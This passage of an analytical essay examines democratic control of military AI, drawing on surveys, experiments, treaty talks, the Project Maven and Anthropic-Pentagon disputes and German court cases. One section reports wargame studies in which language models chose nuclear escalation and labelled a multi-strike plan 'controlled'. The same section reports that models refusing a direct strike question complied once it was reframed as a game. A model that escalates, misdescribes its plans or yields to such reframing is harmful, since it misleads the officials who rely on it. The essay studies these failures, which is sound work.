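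| Country | Satellite images | Evacuation routes | Disrupting communications | Air-strike targets | Suggesting attacks | Destroying units unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| US | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
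| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but only the British leaned against it on average (the midpoint of the scale is 4). Its description is close to the order to defend the border zone. None of the six uses involved capturing territory, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an attacking system would have met more opposition on principle. The question also didn't mention civilians or mistakes.

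These averages probably overstate acceptance, because people who rated none of the six uses were more likely to object to lethal autonomy in principle. A third of the French sample and almost a quarter of the British gave the autonomous system no rating, compared with about a tenth in China and Taiwan. Those who did rate it were divided, especially in Britain and the US, where the standard deviation was almost two points.

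On average, Americans rated the statement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control 6.05 out of 7. Some of them must also have accepted the autonomous defence system. Perhaps, like Wood, they thought a system was under human control if a commander had switched it on against enemy units, or they may not have noticed the conflict.

### What predicts support

General views of AI predicted support best. With other attitudes held constant, people whose belief that AI benefits society was one standard deviation stronger than average scored 0.63 points higher across the six uses. The same difference in hawkishness (willingness to accept military force) was associated with a 0.23-point higher score. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to the overall score, though it lowered support for the fully autonomous system by 0.17 points. Only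 about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, so nationality is a weak predictor of a person's opinion.

People who see AI as dangerous were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.13 points per standard deviation of perceived risk, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. They may think their country cannot leave a dangerous technology to its rivals. Or a high risk score may just mean that someone considers AI powerful, for both good and harm.

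Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Agreeing with any of the four statements about AI's risks signals worry, so these people would appear worried about AI and also rate its military uses highly. The same tendency would produce another result that contradicted the prediction, that people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive. Ipsos removed people who rushed through giving identical answers, but this check would miss those with a milder tendency to agree. That tendency could also hide some of the effect of principled opposition, since the statements measuring it are all worded in one direction too.

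In *Morally Opposed?* (2026), which Jungherr and colleagues cite, Horowitz and Maxey found that some people have a moral conviction about keeping humans in life-and-death decisions, while others object to autonomous weapons or not depending on how well they expect them to work. A government could win over the second group with good test results and lose its support again after one mistaken strike on a bus.

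Support for autonomous weapons also depends on how their use is described. *Adopting AI* (2023) analyses American surveys from 2018 and 2020, in which average support was 2.03 in general but 2.31 when the question described a situation of high importance for national security. A government would describe any situation in which it wanted to use the weapons in roughly those terms. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* adds that earlier experiments relied heavily on American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated approval. Respondents may be less willing to approve of attacks on conscripts in a neighbour's army.

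People can oppose autonomous weapons in a survey without giving anything up, but voting against a government over its weapons means losing whatever else that government offers. Even majority opposition might therefore change few votes. The questions in the nine-country survey were also about human control. They varied how much the AI did by itself, but not whether a parliament, a minister or a colonel had approved its limits, so the answers are weak evidence of how much civilian control people want.

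### Kant's argument about the cost of war

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant gave the classic reason to expect voters to restrain their governments. He argued that citizens who must consent to a war will hesitate, because they will have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A monarch who treats the state as his property, Kant wrote, gives up none of his banquets or hunts, so he may go to war for trivial reasons.

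For the side that has the machines, automation removes most of the first burden Kant listed, having to fight. The other burdens remain, although a government can borrow the money and leave later taxpayers to repay it. Kant's argument also assumes that war requires citizens' consent. If strikes that put no troops at risk are not "hostilities", as the Trump administration argued about its strikes on alleged drug boats, Americans lose their say through Congress in the wars that burden them least.

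The political scientist Erik Gartzke, in *Democracy and Robots*, doubts that automation will make war harmless. Armies fight to make an opponent give in, and destroying machines may not hurt an opponent enough to do that. If only one side has robots, the other cannot win by killing soldiers, so it must concede or attack someone else, most obviously civilians. If both sides have robots, the winner of a battle still needs the loser to accept defeat, and a loser who refuses can keep fighting until the winner starts killing civilians.

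Gartzke expects automation to change where states fight and what they fight over more than how often they fight. A rich state might intervene in places that were never worth its soldiers' lives. He also thinks robots could bring back colonialism, because a state that can hold and police foreign land cheaply may prefer taking what it wants to trading for it. Ports and mines are more vulnerable than businesses that depend on knowledge, since an occupier cannot easily force people to have ideas.

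Gartzke argues that the same machines make repression easier at home and reduce the government's need for citizens as workers and soldiers. The citizens Kant described had bargaining power partly because the ruler could not fight without them. A government with robots might still hold elections, but it could ignore the results with less risk.

Gartzke gives no data for his argument, and the step about occupation is the least convincing. Robots can guard a road more cheaply than infantry, but an occupier also has to run courts, schools and water supplies for people who want it to leave. His prediction about civilians is more plausible, and it affects whether automation would save lives overall.

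### Whether more wars would mean more deaths

Automation could make wars more frequent and still reduce the number of people who die in them. Suppose civilians make up a share *c* of the dead in a typical war, and both sides replace all their soldiers with machines. Each war then kills only the civilians, so total deaths rise only if wars become more than 1/*c* times as frequent. The number of wars would have to more than double if half the dead are civilians, or grow by more than a third if three-quarters are.

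The civilian share of war deaths varies widely. The Falklands War of 1982 killed about 900 servicemen and three civilians, so if no servicemen died, such wars could become about 300 times as frequent before total deaths rose. In the Bosnian War, about 40% of the dead were civilians, so total deaths would rise once such wars became more than two and a half times as frequent.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly point out that nobody opposes body armour for making war too safe. But the calculation assumes that each war kills as many civilians as before. If automation multiplies civilian deaths per war by *m* and the number of wars by *k*, total deaths rise when

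*k* × *m* > 1/*c*

This example assumes that civilians make up half of war deaths. If Gartzke is right that attacks shift to civilians, so that *m* is 1.5, total deaths rise once wars become more than a third more frequent. If *m* is 2, any increase in the frequency of wars raises total deaths. If machines instead halve the number of civilians killed per war, wars could become four times as frequent before total deaths rose.

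The calculation also assumes that both sides automate. By rough estimates, the Iraq War that began in 2003 killed 4,800 coalition troops, 35,000 Iraqi fighters and 100,000 Iraqi civilians. If only the coalition had sent machines, 97% of the deaths would have remained, and a 4% increase in the number of such wars would have offset the lives saved. The restraint Kant described would also weaken most in this kind of war, because the voters who could stop it would not be risking their own soldiers.

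### Drones in place of troops

In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) tested whether Americans are more willing to support an attack when no American can die in it. A representative sample of 1,000 adults imagined being secretary of defense and chose between pairs of proposed attacks. Six features of the attacks varied at random, including the weapon, the objective, the chance of success and the risk to civilians. Each person judged five pairs, which gave 10,000 descriptions of attacks.

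People preferred drone strikes to attacks by ground troops. Using drones raised support by about as much as making an attack likely to succeed or unlikely to kill civilians. But attacks by crewed aircraft were about as popular as drone strikes, even though people thought they were more likely to result in American deaths. Much of the gain in public support may therefore have come when air power replaced infantry, long before drones existed.

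In a second representative experiment, people read a mock news story about a planned attack by either drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Drones again raised support, partly because people expected fewer military casualties, but Walsh and Schulzke call the shift fairly small. In another experiment, drones did not make people more willing to back missions that were likely to fail, which counts against the fear that voters will approve any war their own side can fight safely.

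In June 2014 polling, 56% of Americans favoured drone strikes against the Islamic State and 43% favoured strikes by crewed aircraft. This 13-point gap mattered politically because it separated a majority from a minority. By September, after the group had murdered two American journalists on video, 71% favoured air strikes in Iraq. The questions differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the summer's events seem to have moved opinion about twice as far as the choice of aircraft did.

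Walsh later co-wrote a study that casts doubt on the effect, *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020). The paper points out that leaders may choose drones where ground troops would be in particular danger. Someone who reads that the military plans to use drones may therefore react to what they infer about the mission. In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh told participants that the weather had determined whether the military would use drones or troops, and support no longer differed between the two.

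This is a good reason to distrust the earlier figures, but it doesn't refute Kant. If the weather decides whether troops are sent, the government must have been willing to send them, so respondents may conclude that the danger to the troops was modest. Kant's concern includes wars that no leader would propose if soldiers had to fight them. An experiment that describes the same attack with different weapons cannot show how many more attacks a president with robots would propose. Respondents also judged single attacks rather than a year of occupation, and most of those attacks used weapons that a human pilot controls.

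### Who gets the blame

Once a war has started, voters can restrain leaders only if they hold those leaders responsible for what goes wrong. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative American sample, varying how much a weapon did by itself. They measured support for using force, trust in the weapon, and how much people blamed a drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians.

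Whether people blame the minister who approved the mission matters more for civilian control than whether they blame the operator, which bears on human control. If people blame the operator of an autonomous system less, they could shift the blame to the minister, to the manufacturer, or to no one. An experiment could separate these possibilities. Every participant would read about the same burned bus, but some would be told that a minister had set the threshold for firing and others that it was the factory default. If participants blame the minister less when the threshold was the default, ministers have a political reason to avoid reviewing the settings.

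One of Walsh and Schulzke's results suggests that machines will not always shield leaders from public judgment. They led some people to expect few civilian deaths and others to expect more, then told everyone about the same outcome. Those who had expected fewer deaths expressed more regret and less satisfaction. A government that promotes its weapons as precise may therefore face harsher judgment when they kill civilians, if the public finds out.

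### Following a machine's advice

Many of the safeguards in earlier sections depend on a person checking what software recommends. That person may rely on the software more than its accuracy deserves (automation bias) or reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion). In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

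The participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the features partly or fully hidden. After giving an answer, they usually received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to over-reliance, more so than those who knew a lot.

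Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds.

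Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets volunteered for a small course bonus, did the task three years after the civilians, and may have tried harder. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI confirm it and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 trials with advice if none were excluded. The analysis covers 516.

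Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, so these descriptions were unrelated to its accuracy. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-judged trust, but the cadets were relying only on a claim about testing. A minister who approves a combat control system relies on the same kind of claim, so the safety of that decision depends on the quality of the testing.

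Experiments suggest that distrust can be a problem too. *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports two in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. They tended to be too sceptical of its recommendations, especially when an attack might do a lot of collateral damage, but less so when the aid included features that explained the recommendations. However, hesitating before an attack that could kill many civilians is not obviously a mistake, because someone can accept that the software has identified a target correctly and still doubt that the target is worth the deaths.

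These results seem to conflict with Patriot's record in 2003, when crews believed a false label and killed allied airmen. The difference may be that the cadets could look at the aircraft's wings, while the crew in Kuwait had little except the label. Whether a supervisor trusts software too much probably depends less on her character than on whether she has other evidence. The cadets also risked nothing by being wrong, whereas a commander who ignores a warning may lose her own soldiers.

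Participants in the aircraft experiments committed to an answer before they heard the advice, but an official who approves a machine's plan usually sees the plan first. She has no answer of her own to defend, so the 8% and 18% may understate how often she would accept a bad plan. A ministry could easily copy the experiments' procedure by having the minister write down the area, the hours and the acceptable risk to civilians before seeing the software's proposal for the border zone. The software's engineers would then have to explain every difference between the two.

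### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike the aircraft task, planning for a crisis usually has no right answer. To study how language models handle such a crisis, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three of them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models have since replaced all three. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Small random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

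Payne ran 21 games, and each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of those 14, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. Gemini chose full nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident worsened an already extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing badly.

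Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in one of the six cases without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne cannot be certain that time pressure was the cause.

These games do not show what a model would recommend to a real government. Every game had a winner, nobody died, and no legislature could stop the war, so there was little reason to hold back. No human players took part for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

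Framing can also determine whether a model answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused when researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. Officials should therefore not rely on a model's refusal as a safeguard, because an aide who rewords the question may still get the plan. In a further test, the researchers kept the earlier moves fixed and changed only the language of the game. Defence ministries could test any planning software the same way, since a plan that changes with the wording of the request is a poor basis for deciding to use force.

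An official who has to approve a machine's plan can take two precautions based on Payne's games. The official can judge the plan by its actions rather than by the machine's description of them, since GPT-5.2 in one game called a plan for multiple nuclear strikes "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". The official can also ask for at least one option that gives something up, such as leaving a village or ending the mission early, because the models never chose one unprompted.

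A 72-hour limit on an order protects civilian control because the government must decide again when it expires, but software that optimizes for winning before then may propose more force as the deadline approaches. The order could reduce that risk by ruling out any increase in permitted force near the end and by stating that holding the line until time runs out counts as success. Success is harder to define this way for an order to take the zone, because the mission has failed if the opponent is still there after 72 hours.

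## How civil society has tried to gain control through politics

Since 2013, people who object to the way their government automates its weapons have campaigned for a treaty, refused to build the software, given evidence to parliaments and gone to court. Most of these efforts produced a result, such as a decision to draft international rules that may not be binding, a dropped contract or a judgment. It is harder to tell how much would have happened without them, because armies and ministries had their own reasons for taking some of the same steps.

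### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. It wanted governments to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The campaign worked mainly through the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states had already banned blinding lasers before any army used them widely. The convention's members took up the issue of autonomous weapons at the end of 2013, but five years later they had not even agreed on a definition, according to Politico's *US, Russia block formal talks on whether to ban "killer robots"* (2018). The members decide by consensus, which means that "any one state can block any progress," as the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, put it.

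In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, called for new law on autonomous weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots, it asked states to prohibit unpredictable systems and systems that target people, and to regulate the rest so that humans stay in control. That December, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without agreement on binding rules. Amnesty International UK blamed Russian and American opposition in particular. Some campaigners concluded that negotiations should move outside the convention, as they had for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

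Civil society groups also took their case to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In late 2023, 164 states backed an Austrian resolution on the urgency of the problem, and the ICRC and the UN secretary-general jointly called for a treaty by 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 states voted for another resolution in October 2026, so by that measure support had not grown in three years.

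Support for actual negotiations grew. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported 76 states in favor in September, 70 of them among the convention's 128 members. Two months later the campaign published a count headed *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as supporting such an instrument or open to negotiating one.

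The members met again from 16 to 21 November 2026 with several proposals in front of them.

| Proposal | Timetable | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of negotiation, ending in 2027 | Draft of a binding protocol |
| Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian committee chair | 30 days over 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol |
| United States | Five more years of talks | Optional guidelines |
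| Decision of 21 November | Experts report in 2028 | An "instrument", which states may or may not make binding |

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), it blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. Two EU diplomats said the US, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The states that wanted a treaty softened their position in the last hours because they feared going home with nothing. Delegates reached a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The Swiss chair called it a significant step forward, while one campaigner quoted in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) called it a "nothing burger".

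The campaign deserves much of the credit for getting states to discuss the subject. States put it on the agenda within eight months of the campaign's launch, although the most heavily armed of them would have been content to leave it off. The campaign deserves less credit for national policy, since the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, five months before the launch, and wrote it partly to avoid accidents with its own equipment. There is also no sign that the talks slowed the development of the drones used in Ukraine.

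A treaty negotiated elsewhere might have gone further, though it would bind only the countries that joined. The US, Russia and China never joined the 1997 landmine treaty, yet most of the world stopped using landmines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have recently left the treaty because they think they may need mines against an invasion. Governments in their position would probably be just as reluctant to give up autonomous weapons that defend a border.

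### What the draft rules cover

The new talks start from a text that government experts adopted in September 2026. It affirms that compliance with international law requires human judgment and control, and restricts systems that cannot comply. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the US and others had references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability removed, as well as references to the design and development of weapons. The text also now refers only to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, where it had previously referred to international law as a whole.

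That narrower reference matters for civilian control because humanitarian law applies in war, while human rights law also governs what a state does to its own people in peacetime. If a president sent armed machines against demonstrators, a treaty confined to the law of armed conflict might not apply. The loss of traceability also weakens civilian control, since an inquiry needs to trace an attack back to a setting and the person who entered it.

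The ICRC has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. The order to defend the border zone permits fire at drones, missiles and armoured vehicles but not at people on foot, so it might comply with both prohibitions if the software is predictable enough. The order to take the zone covers soldiers in trenches and would violate the second prohibition. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes that prohibition as covering weapons that deliberately target a human being, so states could dispute whether it applies to an attack on a troop carrier with ten soldiers inside.

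Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, and that better technology cannot change this. She added that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force. This is correct under the law of war, but it addresses only the commander's responsibility. A cabinet could meet all the ICRC's conditions without telling its parliament anything.

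The proposed rules also would not protect most of the people whom drones now kill. According to NPR, the UN attributes 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year to drones. NPR also notes that humans still control such weapons, though very remotely.

### The promise made in Shenzhen

Two days before the Geneva decision, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes an interview in which he described the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

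The first version of the promise would forbid a combat control system, because such a system makes its own decisions from the moment someone activates it. The last version would allow the same system to seize the border zone and kill thousands of people, because a human had started it.

No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Under Xi and President Biden, by contrast, both governments published a commitment in November 2024 to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had already used the phrase "always under human control" in its account of the leaders' September summit, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), but it applied the phrase to AI in general.

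The two governments then took positions in Geneva that were hard to reconcile with the promise. American delegates mentioned the leaders' talks but remained reluctant to accept a treaty, while China was among the states willing to consider a new protocol, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). China may be giving up little, because its diplomats have for years described the weapons they would ban as ones that nobody can stop once they have started and that evolve beyond what their designers expected. Hardly any general would want such a weapon. The old British definition of autonomy was similarly narrow, and hardly any weapon met it.

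Campaigners had spent thirteen years making "human control" a phrase that leaders feel obliged to use, and they may have influenced the wording of the two presidents' agreement, but there is no evidence that they influenced either president. Each president has an obvious interest in keeping the other's machines from starting a war by accident, and wants to be sure that his own forces obey him. An agreement between two presidents gives a legislature no part in deciding which human must be involved.

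### Google's staff and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to search drone video for objects such as vehicles and people. Google supplied some of the software. Most of its employees found out in early 2018, and in April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned. In June the company said it would let the contract lapse the following year, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

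The Google employees got most of what they asked for in two months, which few campaigns have done. Google needed them and could not easily replace them, an advantage that the computer scientists who opposed Reagan's missile shield lacked. But the Pentagon was able to move the work to other companies, above all the data firm Palantir, whose contract for the Maven system had grown to about $1.3 billion by 2025. In February 2024 an American official confirmed that the military had used Maven to help find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. A year later Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

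Any one of five officers in a chain of command can stop an illegal order by refusing to pass it on, but five firms that can supply the same software must all refuse in order to keep it from the government. Suppose each firm has a 70% chance of refusing some use of its models and decides independently. The probability that all five refuse is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the government finds a willing supplier about five times in six. One firm's refusal has more effect if its product is much better than its rivals', or if the military has already built its procedures around that product.

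The employees did more for democratic oversight than for human control. Before 2018 hardly any voters knew that the Pentagon was buying AI to interpret drone video, and afterwards people argued about it publicly. In Feaver's terms, the employees were a fire alarm. They could play this role only because the work was sensitive but not classified and they could quit without going to prison.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

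The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over the limits Anthropic set on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic had offered the models to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir since late 2024, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which had begun to insist on "any lawful use", refused. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) uses the dispute as its main example.

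In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

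Anthropic challenged two supply chain risk designations in separate courts because they were made under separate laws. In August a federal court in California held that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic had denied that it could alter or disable a model already running on the military's own networks. In October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the September ruling still stood.

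Both courts were deciding how a government may treat a supplier. It was up to Congress to decide whether the military may field a weapon that picks its own targets or use AI to watch citizens. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced an AI Guardrails Act in March that would have put limits much like Anthropic's into law, and the bills by Kelly and Schiff followed in June. The Senate committee's text on human judgment dates from the same months. Congress had been adding reporting duties on autonomous weapons to its defence bills since 2023, so it would probably have legislated on the subject without the dispute. The dispute gave it two specific prohibitions to debate and brought the subject much more press coverage.

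Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of autonomous weapons or surveillance, since other firms were willing to sell. It also made the Pentagon more determined to avoid depending on a supplier that sets conditions.

### Whether a supplier should set the limits

One argument for supplier limits is that the company that trained a model has seen it fail in tests and may know better than a procurement office where it is unreliable. Governments also find it harder to rewrite a contract than a directive, which is partly why Davidson and colleagues favour contractual limits. When a supplier pulls out of a deal, the public learns of a government demand that officials would otherwise have settled in private.

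However, voters did not choose the supplier and cannot dismiss it. A company can drop its limits as freely as it adopted them, as Google did in 2025. A government with stricter standards than its supplier also has reason to worry, because an update that makes a model more willing to recommend attacks changes the military's behaviour without any decision by a minister.

Wei and Shu make the state's case in detail. They define "decision sovereignty" as the state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models, which version runs, what the system refuses to do, what it logs, and who gives final approval. A state can keep a human in the loop and still lack this sovereignty if the supplier decides which options that human sees.

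A supplier can gain influence without giving orders or meaning any harm. It can do so by building refusals into the model or its terms of service, changing the model in an update, or threatening to withdraw, which gives it bargaining power even if it never does. It may also hold the only records that explain why the software suppressed an answer. Wei and Shu add that officers gradually come to want what the product can do, so the military begins to follow the vendor's rules out of convenience.

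Wei and Shu propose making every model replaceable. The state would own a layer of software between the supplier's model and the decision. That layer would translate each model's output into a common format, apply the state's rules, send doubtful cases to a person and record what happened. If a supplier withdrew, the military could switch to another model and keep the same rules and logs. Wei and Shu would also have buyers ask whether a mission can continue when one supplier changes its policy, leaves or fails certification.

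This is a sensible way to buy software, and a legislature could demand it. But the argument is conceptual, and Wei and Shu have no experiment to show how well such a layer works. They also keep the internal methods of their own design secret as proprietary, which is odd for a system meant to make military AI easier to audit. They require that a model's output never directly trigger force. A combat control system, which fires without human approval, could not meet this requirement, so the scheme fits planning tools much better than the defence of the border zone.

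Wei and Shu assign decision sovereignty to "a state or authorized military institution", as if the two were interchangeable. A general who wrote the rules, chose the model, kept the logs and approved every attack would satisfy all six conditions, and so would a president who hid the whole system from Congress. Taking the power to set limits away from a supplier strengthens civilian control only if that power passes to someone voters can remove. The Pentagon's complaint that a company should not decide how America fights would be stronger if the Pentagon had asked Congress to decide.

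### The House of Lords inquiry

In January 2023 Britain's House of Lords appointed a committee on AI in weapon systems, and campaigners, academics, military officers and companies gave it evidence. The committee called for "democratic endorsement" of autonomous weapons, although its own members were unelected. They did, however, have time to study the issue and no constituents to please. In its December 2023 report, the committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, keep human control at every stage of a weapon's life, lead international efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command, and give Parliament more information and a larger role.

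The government replied in February 2024 and agreed most readily where it already had a policy. It accepted that people must remain responsible for the use of weapons and that Britain's nuclear weapons must stay under human political control. It declined to adopt a definition, and it still thought existing law was enough and a new treaty unnecessary.

In November 2024, after a change of government, the Ministry of Defence published rules on dependable AI that require its organisations to name a senior officer responsible for its ethical use. The ministry was already working on these rules before the committee reported, so it would probably have published them anyway, perhaps with less urgency. In June 2025 the government's defence review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors with weapons and speed up attacks. In Geneva in November 2026, diplomats accused Britain and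 other states of resisting binding rules.

Parliament seems to have gained no legal right to approve an autonomous weapon or to learn where the armed forces use one. Even its say over going to war rests on a convention that governments can set aside, as prime ministers did when they ordered air strikes on Syria in 2018 and Yemen in 2024 without asking the Commons first. The inquiry's main product was a useful public record, including evidence from Enemark and others on what "control" means. A select committee can only make recommendations, and ministers accepted the least demanding ones.

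### The relay station at Ramstein

Unlike a committee that can only advise, a court can compel a government to act, but it needs someone with a right to sue. In August 2012 an American drone strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamir killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, a preacher who had spoken against al-Qaeda, and his cousin Waleed, a policeman. Their relatives sued in the American courts. In 2017 an appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, ruling that such strikes were a political question for the other branches of government. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the result but called congressional oversight "a joke—and a bad one at that".

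The relatives had also sued Germany in 2014, with help from human rights organisations in Berlin and London. They asked the courts to make Germany stop the US from using its air base at Ramstein, in western Germany, for strikes that endangered them. Their argument depended on the base's role in relaying signals to the drones. The Earth's curvature prevents a pilot in Nevada from reaching a drone over Yemen directly, so the signal crosses the Atlantic by cable to Ramstein and goes from there to a satellite.

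The relatives lost in Cologne in 2015 and partly won in Münster in 2019, where judges ordered the German government to check whether US strikes through Ramstein complied with international law and, if necessary, to press the US to comply. A higher court reversed that order in 2020. In July 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected their complaint, but it accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from another state's attacks. The duty arises if the attacks have a sufficient connection with German state authority and there is a serious danger that they systematically violate international law. The court found no such danger here and gave considerable weight to the government's view of the law as long as that view was defensible.

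Drone strikes relayed through Ramstein continued during eleven years of litigation, and an order to close the relay might only have moved it, because the US had planned a second one in Sicily. But the case helped make facts about the base public. For years the German government had said it had no reliable knowledge of activities there. In 2016, with the lawsuit and press reports adding to the pressure, it told the Bundestag that the US had confirmed using Ramstein to relay drone signals.

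The court's test would be hard to meet in a case about software, because one burned bus does not show a systematic violation. To prove a pattern, the survivors would need the system's logs and firing thresholds, which belong to the government that attacked them. A strike that went through Ramstein also depended on a signal passing through German territory, while a system that follows limits loaded before launch may need no relay. As weapons become more autonomous, an allied government and the people who could have sued it both lose this leverage.

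### Control over the decision to go to war

All of these efforts concerned how war should be fought and took the war itself as given. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who told a UN meeting in Geneva in 2016 that autonomous weapons could not comply with the law of war, now considers this focus too narrow. In *l/legal War*, Suchman (2025) proposes extending "meaningful human control" to include democratic governance of both particular weapons and the decision to start wars.

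American practice supports Suchman's argument. The US campaigns over Libya in 2011 and in the Caribbean in 2025 both continued past the 60-day limit on hostilities that Congress has not authorised. Humans controlled the weapons in both, so a treaty requiring a human decision before each shot would not have changed either campaign.

Campaigners had a practical reason to concentrate on the weapon. The convention in Geneva works by consensus among 128 governments, many of which do not allow free elections. China and Russia can discuss a soldier's ability to stop a drone, but they will not discuss giving voters the power to stop a war. A demand as broad as Suchman's has to go to each country's legislature, where the usual obstacle is the governing party's reluctance to restrain its own leader.

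Her proposal also leaves open what a citizen should do about an order given in a war the legislature has approved. German law offers a partial answer, because a Bundestag mandate covers the area and duration of the fighting as well as the war itself. Even if voters won control over the decision to fight, somebody would still need to check the weapons' settings.

### The democratic offset

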